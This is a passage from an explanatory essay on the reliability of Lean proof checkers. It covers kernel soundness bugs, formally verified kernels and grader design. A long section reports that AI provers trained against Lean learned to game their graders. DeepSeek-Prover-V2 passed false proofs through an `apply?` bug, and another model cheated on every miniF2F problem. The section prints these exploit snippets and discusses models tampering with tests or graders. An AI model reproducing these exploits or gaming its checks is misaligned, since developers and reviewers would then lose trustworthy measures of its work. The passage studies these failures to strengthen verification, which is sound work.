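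Lean's documentation isn't yet consistent on this point. The Lake chapter still describes comparator as necessary only in high-risk scenarios, including work with "potentially unaligned AI systems". The stricter advice is easier to follow because users know whether anyone has read a proof but usually can't tell whether the model that wrote it was aligned.

The table shows which failures each level of checking can detect. Each column adds one check to those on its left. The comparator column covers the case where only the official kernel rechecks the proof.

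| Failure | Check marks | Axiom audit | lean4checker | Comparator | Second checker in comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the theorem itself | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `sorry` in an earlier theorem it uses | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Added axiom, or use of `native_decide` | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Axiom whose name imitates a standard one | no | only if the reader notices | only if the reader notices | yes | yes |
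| Declaration added without a kernel check | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Corrupted compiled file | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Altered definition behind the statement | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Code that attacks the computer | no | no | no | if the sandbox holds | if the sandbox holds |
| Kernel bug that survives export, such as #14576 | no | no | no | no | unless the second checker also accepts the proof |
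| Mistake in the trusted statement | no | no | no | no | no |

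## Smaller kernels and formally verified kernels

Second checkers and comparator limit what someone can do with a kernel bug, but they don't prevent bugs. To prevent them, Paulson would move complicated features out of the kernel, so that mistakes in those features can't make a false theorem pass. Breitner and Carneiro have worked on checkers that are themselves proved correct. Some Lean users wanted to restrict the metaprograms that send bad declarations to the kernel.

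### Theorems as a protected type

Paulson starts from a design about fifty years old. Robin Milner created the programming language ML for building proof assistants. In this design, the kernel defines a type of theorems, here called `thm`, and hides how to build its members. Code outside the kernel can store, print or pass on a theorem, but it can create a new one only by calling the kernel's functions, each of which applies a rule of inference.

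The small theorem `t1`, that p implies q → p, takes three calls in a simplified kernel of this kind:

```
assume p       gives    p ⊢ p
discharge q    gives    p ⊢ q → p
discharge p    gives      ⊢ p → q → p
```

Anything to the left of ⊢ is an assumption. `assume p` returns the theorem that p follows from p. `discharge` adds a condition to the statement and removes it from the assumptions if it was among them. After the last call, the program has a theorem without assumptions and doesn't need to keep the steps that led to it. ML's type checker rejects a tactic whose code tries to create a `thm` for `False` without calling the kernel.

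Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light follow this design. They don't need proof terms, which Paulson calls dead weight because of the memory they take up.

### Deriving inductive types

Paulson's more important complaint is that Lean's kernel has its own code for inductive types, including the code for nested types that Kumar exploited. He cites Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. The kernels of the HOL systems have no code for inductive types. HOL Light, for instance, has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and everything else comes from definitions and proofs.

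The even numbers are a simple example of the toil. Lean users can define them inductively, by stipulating that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is. Without inductive definitions, one can start from an operation on sets of numbers:

F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ S}

A set S is closed if F(S) is contained in S, meaning that S contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. We can define the even numbers as the intersection of all closed sets. Induction over the even numbers follows from this definition. If a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 2 whenever it holds for n, then the numbers with that property form a closed set. Every closed set contains all the even numbers, so every even number has the property.

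This uses only basic facts about sets, and the kernel treats the result like any other definition. Isabelle automates the construction and uses a more general version for lists, trees and nested types. For recursive functions, it starts from a relation with no infinite descending chains and proves by induction that a function satisfying the desired equations exists. A bug in this automation could make a construction fail, but it can't produce a false theorem because the kernel checks every step.

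The extra work falls on the developers. Paulson says the work "really is like breaking rocks", and he can see why others avoid it. In the 1980s he laboriously derived a large class of recursive functions inside Martin-Löf type theory, a relative of Lean's logic. He later learned that he had been expected to add a rule for recursion instead, and years afterwards he saw his paper cited as if he had.

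The bugs of July and August mostly support him. Two of the eight were in the code for nested types. Three came from the kernel's tests for whether a type is a proposition and whether two terms are equal after computation. HOL kernels need neither test, because proofs are not objects in their logic and the kernels don't compute to compare terms. The other three were a leftover variable, a hole in the module system and an overflowing counter. A kernel with fewer features could have bugs like these too.

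Paulson isn't sure why systems like Lean can't derive recursion from something more basic, but he suspects a technical reason. A large part of it is probably that Lean's kernel has to compute when it compares types. A Lean type can contain a number, as in `Vector Nat 4`, the type of lists of four natural numbers. The kernel accepts a member of `Vector Nat (2 + 2)` where `Vector Nat 4` is expected because it can compute 2 + 2. If addition were derived, 2 + 2 = 4 would be a theorem that the user had to cite to convert one type to the other. Types in the HOL systems can't contain numbers, so the problem doesn't arise there.

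### What proof terms are for

Lean's developers also have a reason to keep proof terms despite their overhead. De Moura considers it one of their main advantages that a kernel can check them in its own process, separate from the code that produced them.

A protected type gives no such separation. A HOL Light proof is an OCaml program that runs in the same process as the kernel. OCaml's `Obj.magic` function relabels a value of any type as a value of any other, so a malicious proof could use it to forge a `thm`. Hanson's trick with the relabelled integer was much the same, and exporting the proof to text defeated it. To judge a stranger's HOL Light proof, one has to read the code or restrict what it can do. HOL systems can be made to record their proofs for a separate checker, but then they again need memory to store them.

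The design does not guarantee a sound system either. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, though he thinks far fewer than certain other systems. His argument for small kernels seems stronger than his argument against proof terms, and one can accept the first without the second, since a system could derive its inductive types and still store proofs for others to check.

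### Translating inductive types inside Lean

Something close to this already exists for Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the failed experiment that it came out of. On 30 July, Breitner asked Anthropic's model Claude to write a fork of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a small set-theory proof system built on Milner's design. Every Lean expression `e` stood for a set, written [e]. The checker had to prove [e] ∈ [t] whenever it worked out that `e` had type `t`, and [e] = [e'] whenever it simplified `e` to `e'`.

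Such a program doesn't need to be correct in general, because each proof it accepts comes with a justification in a simpler logic. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough for practical use. It was slow partly because of the bookkeeping and partly because of repeated work, which he calls the "certification tax". To simplify `(fun x => b) a`, a checker puts `a` in place of `x` in `b`. An ordinary checker can rely on the typing rules to ensure that `a` is a suitable input. The experimental checker only had a record of which set the whole expression belongs to, so it had to work out the types again before each such step.

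Breitner abandoned the program but kept one part, which he announced on 17 August as lean-inductive-models. Given an inductive type, the tool builds a substitute from five basic types: equality, quotients, a type with a single member, pairs and the natural numbers. It also generates ordinary Lean theorems stating that the substitute obeys the rules of the original. For trees, one such theorem would specify what the recursor returns for a node with a given list of subtrees.

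A checker can then check these theorems like any others. If the tool has made a mistake, a theorem should fail to check. The checker should also detect the meaningless label in Kumar's declaration, because the label would end up inside an ordinary term, and checkers check every part of an ordinary term.

As in the `Vector` example, the obstacle is that the original type's rules hold by computation while the substitute's hold by proof, so Lean can't silently swap one for the other. This makes the tool more useful to people who write or verify checkers than to people who write proofs. Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In late November, Lean Kernel Arena listed a checker called ind-models, which, judging by its name, uses the tool. It gave the right answer on all 97 invalid and all 150 valid proofs, and took 36 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, about two minutes more than the official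 kernel.

### Candle and lean4lean

Breitner thinks that the real fix was always clear, namely checkers that come with a proof that they never accept a false statement.

The HOL family has had a formally verified prover for years. Candle, the version of HOL Light that Kumar co-wrote, has a correctness theorem for the whole running program: every theorem that the machine code produces is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of the HOL systems. The developers carried out the proof in HOL4, and could extend it to machine code because they built Candle on CakeML, which has a verified compiler. As long as the correctness theorem's assumptions hold, a `thm` cannot be forged in Candle, since CakeML has no equivalent of `Obj.magic`.

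However, Candle can't check Lean proofs, so it can't help someone who has doubts about Mathlib or the proof of Fermat's theorem. Lean's logic is also harder to verify than higher-order logic, largely because of the features that Paulson would leave out.

Carneiro has been working on that harder problem for several years. His lean4lean project consists of a checker, a formal description of Lean's type theory, and an unfinished proof that the checker follows the theory. In 2024 *Lean4Lean* reported a correctness proof for parts of the kernel. The work had already exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

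The unfinished consistency proof did not expose the Collatz bug, which lean4lean's checker shared. On 1 August de Moura wrote that the proof did not yet cover inductive types, and added that anyone trying to finish it would have found the bug. That is very plausible, because the proof would need every argument in an accepted declaration to be well typed, and nothing in the code ensured this for the argument that disappeared. But a partial verification does not protect the parts it has yet to cover, and people tend to leave the hardest parts until last.

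In October de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. On 3 December Breitner could report only rumours that AI had completed the theory but that it was not yet published. Lean now has other verified checkers, but the project is still important because lean4lean closely follows the official C++ code. A finished proof would therefore be the best evidence yet that the official kernel's algorithm is correct.

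### A verified kernel for Lean

Breitner decided not to wait for lean4lean. Claude wrote a different kernel, con-leche, and its proof under his heavy supervision. De Moura announced con-leche on 15 October as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent.

"Consistent" here means that any collection of declarations con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in which types correspond to sets and terms to their members. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This argument rules out every trick for producing such a proof, including tricks nobody has thought of, whereas a test suite only covers known ones.

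The formally verified checker con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and in de Moura's comparison it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Lean users used con-leche to check it.

The guarantee covers only what con-leche accepts, so a program that rejected every proof would satisfy the same theorem. In the late-November results, con-leche gave no verdict on six of the 150 valid proofs. Two of these seem to be files that merely number their entries unusually, but another is a large export of a real project.

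A more serious gap is that the proof covers con-leche's Lean source code, while the program that runs is compiled machine code that uses Lean's runtime. The string-slicing error that Trail of Bits found, which was present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, made compiled code behave differently from its definition in the logic. If con-leche relied on a function with an error like this, the running checker could accept a false theorem even though its consistency proof was valid.

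To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Because the two deliberately share an algorithm, running both tests the algorithm little more than running one. But they use different compilers and runtimes, which are very unlikely to contain the same error.

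| Checker | What its developers have proved | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel 4.35.0 | nothing | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| lean4lean | parts of the checker; the rest in progress | 97 | 143 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | consistency of whatever it accepts | 94, no verdict on 3 | 144, no verdict on 6 | 17.0 min |
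| con-ron | that it follows con-leche's algorithm | 94, no verdict on 3 | 144, no verdict on 6 | 9.6 min |

### What a verified checker still takes for granted

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. This assumption is unavoidable. Lean's logic is as strong as standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean could prove that theory consistent only if Lean were itself inconsistent. Candle's proof needs a comparable assumption about a weaker set theory.

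Consistency alone is a rather weak guarantee, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about whole numbers. For example, if standard set theory is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "standard set theory is inconsistent", yet the new theory proves something false about whole numbers. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) rule out this kind of mismatch for Lean by proving that a statement about whole numbers, or about sets of them, is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in the set theory with inaccessible cardinals. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a valid Lean disproof would mean that it can also be disproved in that set theory.

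Readers also have to trust the specification, which for con-leche is the formal definition of a model and the statement of the consistency theorem. If either were wrong, a valid proof could still show something other than what readers think it shows. The specification is far shorter than the proof, so people can read it.

Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, which an AI wrote, even though the point was to stop relying on that kernel. This apparent circularity is a limited concern because a flawed proof would have to trigger a kernel bug to pass, and the known bugs need a deliberately constructed input. Other checkers can also recheck the proof. The Arena's valid proofs include a large export of con-leche, presumably with its consistency proof, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept it.

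Con-leche users also rely on the compiler, runtime and operating system. Candle's proof removes the need to trust the compiler, but its guarantee still depends on an accurate description of the processor, and no proof can stop a faulty memory chip from flipping a bit. To guard against memory errors caused by software, Lean now ships a variant of the official kernel that aborts when it detects corrupted memory. The ordinary kernel might continue and give a wrong answer.

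### Restricting metaprograms

Restricting metaprogramming would instead stop bad declarations before they reach the kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that users can change almost anything about how Lean turns source text into proof terms, and that the code they write for this can do anything while Lean processes the file, including reading and writing other files. The post calls this "terrifying from a formal verification and security standpoint".

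The critics have a point, because Kumar's and Hulin's exploits both needed a metaprogram, as did all the kernel errors that OpenAI's model had found by 1 August. If Lean had prevented source files from sending declarations directly to the kernel, nobody could have delivered those exploits as ordinary Lean source.

The exported version of the Collatz exploit supports de Moura's reply that attackers can bypass the elaborator anyway, because it is plain text that anyone can produce without a metaprogram.

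A restriction would also block legitimate work. Mathematicians use the same facilities to add notation, and tactics are metaprograms, so Mathlib could hardly exist without these facilities. A narrower rule that blocked only direct access to the kernel would disrupt less of this work, but tactics and other tools that create declarations would need exceptions, which attackers would try to abuse.

De Moura wants the kernel to reject ill-typed declarations on its own and in its own process. Running the kernel in a separate process stopped Hulin's exploit but not the Collatz exploit. Stopping that one required changing the kernel itself.

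De Moura is right about soundness, but the critics' worry about running a stranger's code is a separate problem. Lean's developers have addressed it with isolation, leaving metaprogramming unchanged. Version 4.35.0 added `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option adds nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the hardened official kernel.

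### Hales's assessment and the work ahead

Hales published his assessment of Lean's reliability on 9 October, six days before de Moura announced the verified kernels. He led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which used HOL Light and Isabelle, so he knows the older design well. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

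Hales is fairly reassuring about Lean's logic, citing Werner's translations and the fact that type theory makes anything like Russell's paradox a syntax error. He is less reassuring about the programs that implement it. 虎嗅网's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hales's post on Terence Tao's blog, describes a "summer of soundness bugs" and treats the Collatz disproof as evidence that computer checking is not infallible. According to the article, Hales and Tao worry more deeply about whether people will still understand why a proof holds, and whether they can trust the whole chain of checks, once AI both writes and verifies proofs on a large scale.

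Con-leche answers much of the concern about programs. It doesn't help anyone understand a proof, since a verified kernel's result on 13 million lines is as opaque as any other kernel's.

Lean's developers are taking some of Paulson's advice. Adjedj's renovation, tracked as issue #14977, is meant to simplify Lean's logic and make checkers easier to write. De Moura reports that Adjedj has submitted several of the changes and is also working on even simpler kernels. Breitner makes each change in con-leche too and repairs its consistency proof to match. If a change made the logic inconsistent, he should be unable to repair the proof, so this is a much stronger test than running the new kernel on old examples.

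The size of AI-written proofs may be the harder problem. De Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to the largest developments. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, about twenty times as many as Mathlib, and people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. The Lean FRO is working on a binary format for exported proofs and on checkers that recheck only what has changed, but neither was ready when de Moura wrote in October. Until they are, the projects that are too large for a human to referee will also be the hardest to check with a second kernel, whether or not that kernel is verified.

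## Whether models trained against Lean learn to cheat it

AI developers also use Lean to train the models that write proofs. An attempt that tricks the grader earns the same reward as a real proof, so training can reinforce the trick. This happened to at least two models in 2025. Both got the software around the kernel to report success on proofs that the kernel had rejected or never received, but neither got a false proof past the kernel itself.

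### Why training favours an exploit

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model of that name. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model gets 256 problems stated in Lean and writes 32 attempted proofs of each. An attempt that Lean verifies earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0. The training algorithm compares the 32 attempts at each problem and adjusts the model to write more attempts like those that passed and fewer like those that failed. In an earlier, simpler stage, DeepSeek collected the attempts that passed and trained the next version of the model to imitate them.

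Neither method looks at why an attempt passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's honest attempts pass 10% of the time. In 1% of its attempts, it happens to write something that triggers a bug in the grader, and those attempts always pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 pass by the exploit and 99 of the other 990 pass honestly. The exploit made up 1% of the attempts but 9% of the passes. If the next version imitates the passes exactly, it will use the exploit in 9% of its attempts, and so on:

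| Round | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Real proofs per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 99 |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 91 |
| 3 | 50% | 55% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 92% | 9 |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 1 |

The developers see a pass rate that climbs from 11% to 99%, while the model almost stops proving anything.

A real model would also get better at honest proofs, which the example ignores. But a general exploit works on every problem, while a good technique for inequalities helps only with inequalities. The exploit has the biggest advantage on the hardest problems. If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from them because none did better than another. If one attempt succeeds by using the exploit and the other 31 fail, the model learns only the exploit from that problem.

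Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model happens to find it. In a reply to Rute (2025) in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, the maintainer of SafeVerify expects any model trained against Lean to use an exploit once it finds one, "because as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs". De Moura put it more bluntly on a slide for a talk at Stanford in May 2026: "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut."

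### The "skill" that DeepSeek's model discovered

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025 in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues reported that the large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark from an undergraduate mathematics competition. To their surprise, the small model solved 13 that the large one had missed. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary number. The paper described the small model's result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and printed two examples in an appendix.

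Users began discussing the release on the Lean community's chat in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread opened by Jiang (2025). The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both examples used a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance without it. Rute noticed that a proof ignored most of its theorem's assumptions.

`apply?` is a search aid. It looks through the library for theorems that might prove the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean should then warn the user. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause, and Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO reduced it to three lines:

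```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

The second line mentions a type without specifying its level, which should cause an error. The third line inserts a `sorry` marked as "Lean has already reported an error here", although `apply?` had not reported one. When Lean then reached the error from the second line, it found the marked `sorry` in the error message and suppressed the message to avoid reporting the same problem twice. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem further, so Lean never reached the step that warns about `sorry` and never sent the theorem to the kernel. `Cardinal.toNat` mattered because it brings in an unspecified level, as `Type _` does.

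Morrison called this a user interface bug, not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the supposed proof of `False`. If a later line refers to `f`, Lean reports that `f` doesn't exist. DeepSeek's grader didn't check for that. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, said that version's grader relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way.

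Several standard checks missed the false proofs too:

| Check, in Lean 4.9.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Editor | no errors or warnings |
| `lake build` | succeeds |
| lean4checker | passes, because there is no theorem to recheck |
| `#print axioms` | error: the theorem doesn't exist |
| Rob Lewis's autograder, written for students' homework | fails: declaration not found |
| SafeVerify | fails: theorem not found in the submission |

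The checks that worked all looked for the theorem by name. Rute wondered whether Mathlib's automatic checks would have let the trick through, and asked about them in a separate thread (Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*). Buzzard replied that they would have blocked it, because Mathlib rejects files containing tactics that leave messages behind, as `apply?` does.

### How much of the result was false

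Users found three false proofs: the two in the appendix and one among the 439 solutions DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems. SafeVerify's maintainer adapted the tool to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on the released solutions. It rejected the known false proof. One other solution ran out of memory while compiling but passed on a larger machine.

The large model's headline score changed less than many users expected. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran all 49 of its proofs through SafeVerify, and they all passed. He then compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that two contained mistakes that made them much easier. The score fell to 47 because of these mistakes, not the exploit. The exploit mostly affected the small model's 13 extra solutions.

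DeepSeek revised the paper in July 2025. According to users who compared the versions, the new one describes the bug and acknowledges that the small model used it to pass several PutnamBench problems. It also says the behaviour is "noticeably absent" from the large model's output, but the large model seems to have used the exploit at least once, in the false miniF2F proof. The original paper credited the large model with all 18 miniF2F validation problems in one algebra category, and the revision credits it with 17. DeepSeek also removed the false proof from its released files.

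The model seems to have learned this from being rewarded, rather than having a bad habit that happened to get past Lean. Zhu first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind because `Cardinal.toNat` was irrelevant to those proofs. Xin had never seen `apply?` in the previous model's proofs, which suggests that the habit appeared with the new training.

Rute was puzzled that the model didn't use `apply?` more, since it could "solve" everything that way. Leni Aniva, who develops another tool for connecting AI to Lean, suggested that training had ended before the model came to rely on it. Two features of the setup probably also slowed the spread of the exploit. `apply?` went unnoticed only when combined with an unspecified level, so most attempts that used it alone would have received no reward. DeepSeek also chose training problems that the model could already solve some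 of the time, so legitimate proofs were rewarded too.

It is even harder to tell whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. In the discussion that Nowak started, Rute noted that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen the model's reasoning, in which `apply?` may have looked like a legitimate step. For the small model's proofs, there may be no reasoning to see, because it wrote them in a mode that produces a proof without first working through the problem.

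### A model that cheated on every problem

In September 2025, Gittis (2025), in *Potential tactic bug*, reported something much closer to the invented example. A model he was training had reached 99.83% on miniF2F, and every one of its proofs used the same bug. Slightly simplified, they ended like this:

```
exfalso               -- ignore the goal and prove False instead
apply lt_irrefl 2     -- False follows from 2 < 2
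apply lt_of_lt_of_le  -- 2 < 2 follows from 2 < b and b ≤ 2
bound                 -- proves 2 < 3
positivity            -- proves 0 ≤ 2
```

No number b is both greater than 2 and at most 2. But Lean allows a proof to leave the value of b unspecified for a while, and the last two tactics used different values. `bound` treated b as 3, and `positivity` treated it as 0. Each finished its own part of the proof, so Lean displayed "No Goals", which Gittis's grader counted as success.

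The kernel then put the parts together and rejected the proof because they didn't fit. Lean printed the kernel's error beside the theorem's name, a place the grader did not check. Because the first line discards the original problem, the same few lines work on any theorem.

Gittis and DeepSeek could both have avoided the problem by checking whether the kernel had accepted a theorem with the right name and statement. Comparator, released in October 2025, does this and would have rejected every false proof described so far in this section.

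### What audits of released proofs can detect

*ProofGate*, a 2026 audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, had more reassuring results. It covers 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. None contained a hidden `sorry`, and the only extra axioms came from 11 Kimina proofs that used `native_decide`. DeepSeek originally released 439 solutions and later removed the false one, so the audit apparently covers the corrected set. The audit can't show how often the models cheated in training, because developers publish only attempts that passed their own grader, and they sometimes clean those up first.

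Yang and colleagues could not audit a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. This doesn't mean that the model cheated, but outsiders can't check the 90.4% score that *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports for it.

The audit found more trouble in the statements. An automatic comparison of the formal and informal versions flagged 15.2% of the problems in DeepSeek's miniF2F test set as mismatched. This measure is rough because it relies on a language model to assess similarity, but it comes within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert annotation. A mismatch can make a problem harder, easier or impossible. The models didn't write these statements, so a proof of an easier one isn't a forgery, but it still earns the full reward. DeepSeek's revised paper describes a problem from another benchmark whose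 assumptions contradicted each other, which the model used to prove the theorem.

Rute had seen this pattern in his own work on the prover Graph2Tac, which used an axiom of `False` that its developers had forgotten to exclude. A better kernel can't fix such mistakes, because the proofs follow the kernel's rules.

### How the Collatz disproof differs

As in these cases, an AI helped produce the Collatz disproof, which passed a check it should have failed, but the disproof has little else in common with them.

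| | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Gittis's model | Collatz disproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked for the exploit? | nobody, as far as anyone knows | nobody | Kumar or the model; accounts differ |
| Did a training reward drive it? | very probably | yes | no evidence that it did |
| Who was deceived? | the paper's authors | nobody, for long | two checkers, but apparently no expert |
| What did it get past? | a grader that read warnings | a grader that read "No Goals" | the kernel and an old version of nanoda |

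A person chose to publish the Collatz proof and gave it a title that invited suspicion. Exploiting its two bugs together also took much more care than exploiting `apply?`, and according to the Lean release note, Kumar demonstrated the combination. People who examined the proof could tell it was a cheat, as could Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek's researchers, however, published their model's use of `apply?` as a mathematical skill. That exploit was cruder but fooled more people, mainly because nobody expected it.

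The Collatz episode is therefore evidence about capability. By July 2026, an expert with a strong model could build a proof of `False` that passed the official kernel and a separately written checker. Fifteen months earlier, the best-known exploit by a prover had relied on a missing error message. The episode is much weaker evidence of what a model would do unprompted, since the instructions Kumar gave are not public. In the training cases, the models had a clear incentive to cheat, but their exploits were weak. No publicly documented case shows a model finding its own way past the kernel in pursuit of a training reward.

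### Where OpenAI's bug reports came from

A model trained against Lean may already have learned to cheat it. OpenAI reported most of the kernel bugs fixed in July and August 2026, and some people who work on formal methods have asked whether its models found all of them in deliberate searches or came across some while cheating in training. No public account settles the question.

The available evidence suggests that the exploits came from deliberate search rather than discovery in training. The first reports came from a model that specialized in security, and an OpenAI agent built the two August exploits of the kernel's cache only after Selsam had reported the flaw, which is the usual order in security research. Both exploits also need hashes that collide in one place and not in another, which a model is unlikely to produce by accident while working on a competition problem. The exploit based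 on the level `imax 1 0` is much simpler, so a model could more plausibly discover it in training.

It is clearer how two other bugs were found. A person was in charge and used the model as a tool when Hulin found his kernel bug and when Trail of Bits found the string-slicing error.

If OpenAI went looking for the bugs, it was using its models to repair a tool it relies on. If a bug instead surfaced in training, a model had already earned rewards for false proofs that the official kernel accepted, and it would matter how many rounds passed before anyone noticed. OpenAI could clear this up by describing how its models first found each bug.

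### Proof checkers compared with test suites

Most of the automatic graders that developers use for coding models are weaker than Lean. A common one is a suite of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Suppose that the task is to write a function that doubles a number, and that the tests try 1 and 5. This function passes:

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat :=
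  if n = 1 then 2 else if n = 5 then 10 else 0
```

The tests are correct but don't cover the other numbers, and nobody can write a test for every number. In Lean, the developer can instead ask for a proof of `∀ n, double n = n + n`. The function above gives 0 for 2, so the statement is false and has no valid proof. To pass, a model would need a bug in the checker or in the software around it.

Proofs are also easier to recheck than programs. When users discovered DeepSeek's exploit, they could run a better checker on hundreds of old proofs overnight. To recheck a program that has passed weak tests, somebody first has to think of a test it would fail.

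But only the kernel has this advantage, and a grader has other parts. DeepSeek's and Gittis's models got past the code that interpreted Lean's output. Coding agents can do the same to a test suite, for example by editing the test file. A mistake in a formal statement is the same kind of problem as a missing test, because the grader then rewards something other than what the developer wanted.

Recent models still cheat. In December 2026, a tracker run by the security startup Gray Swan recorded AI agents cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

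That range doesn't give a rate for Lean, where cheating is harder. But even a low rate would matter in training. One of DeepSeek's training rounds contained 8,192 attempts. If 0.8% of them used an exploit and passed, the model would have about 66 successful exploits to learn from.

### Whether cheating Lean teaches deception

A false proof in a training run makes the model's mathematical ability harder to measure. It is also a safety concern, because a model rewarded for getting past a flawed checker may learn to look for flaws in whatever judges its work. Developers could add a second AI to watch for cheating and penalize the cheating it catches, but the tricks it misses would survive. A model that has learned to beat both the kernel and the monitor could probably fool many people too.

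In the DeepSeek discussion, David Xu pointed out that Lean's metaprograms can run commands on the computer, so a model could in principle go beyond odd tactics and take over the program that grades it. Zhu thought this very unlikely, because such behaviour doesn't appear in the training data. Alex Meiburg disagreed, saying it might start innocently. A model that needs a large number for a proof might call Python from inside Lean to compute it, earn a reward, and so learn to use the operating system. Later, when a proof won't pass, it might use the same access to tamper with the test. Zhu accepted the criticism. Meiburg added that he saw no need to worry until a model was seen making such a call.

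There is a good case that the Lean exploits seen so far did not teach models to cheat deliberately. Gittis's model could repeat its five lines without any idea of a grader, let alone a wish to mislead one. A model can learn such lines as it learns any tactic that often works, and they stop working once someone fixes the grader. The large DeepSeek model also kept producing real proofs, and all 49 of its PutnamBench solutions passed a strict recheck. Neither case included a test of whether the model became less honest in other tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the habit spread.

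This defence weakens as models become more capable. Someone can write `apply?` without understanding why it passes, but it's hard to imagine a model building an exploit like the one in the Collatz disproof without representing, in some form, what the checker fails to check. Rewarding such an exploit in training would be much closer to rewarding deliberate deception. The more hopeful evidence comes from exploits that are too simple to test this concern properly.

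Developers can guard against cheating before they know whether models learn to do it. In May 2025, the maintainer of SafeVerify advised laboratories to use the safest available proof checking in the training loop, even if it is slower, because repairing a model after training would be worse. A strict grader removes the reward for simple tricks before the model learns them. But a model can still be rewarded for proving faulty statements, which are far more common than kernel bugs, so developers have to check the statements as well.

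The strict check also has to run where the model can't change it. During the DeepSeek discussion, Aniva proposed a Lean setting, `forbid_new_axioms true`, that would block `sorry` and any added axioms for the rest of a file. Mario Carneiro replied that this would work until the model learned to write `forbid_new_axioms false`.

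## Judging a surprising theorem that has passed the checks

A reader can still ask whether a theorem is believable after it has passed every check. Readers had reason to doubt Kumar's disproof before anyone had looked at the kernel, because it didn't name a number that never reaches 1.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Five days before Kumar published, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on X that another famous conjecture was false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he found the counterexample with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

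The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which calculate a new point from the coordinates of an old one by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), where

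```
a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes, and anyone who can differentiate polynomials can confirm it. Yet the map sends different points to the same place:

```
( 1, −1,   5)  →  (0, 2, 0)
(−1,  2,   8)  →  (0, 2, 0)
( 0,  2, −16)  →  (0, 2, 0)
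```

For the first point, xy is −1, so 1 + xy is 0 and a is 0. The other coordinates are b = −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 and c = 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to three different points. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case is still open.

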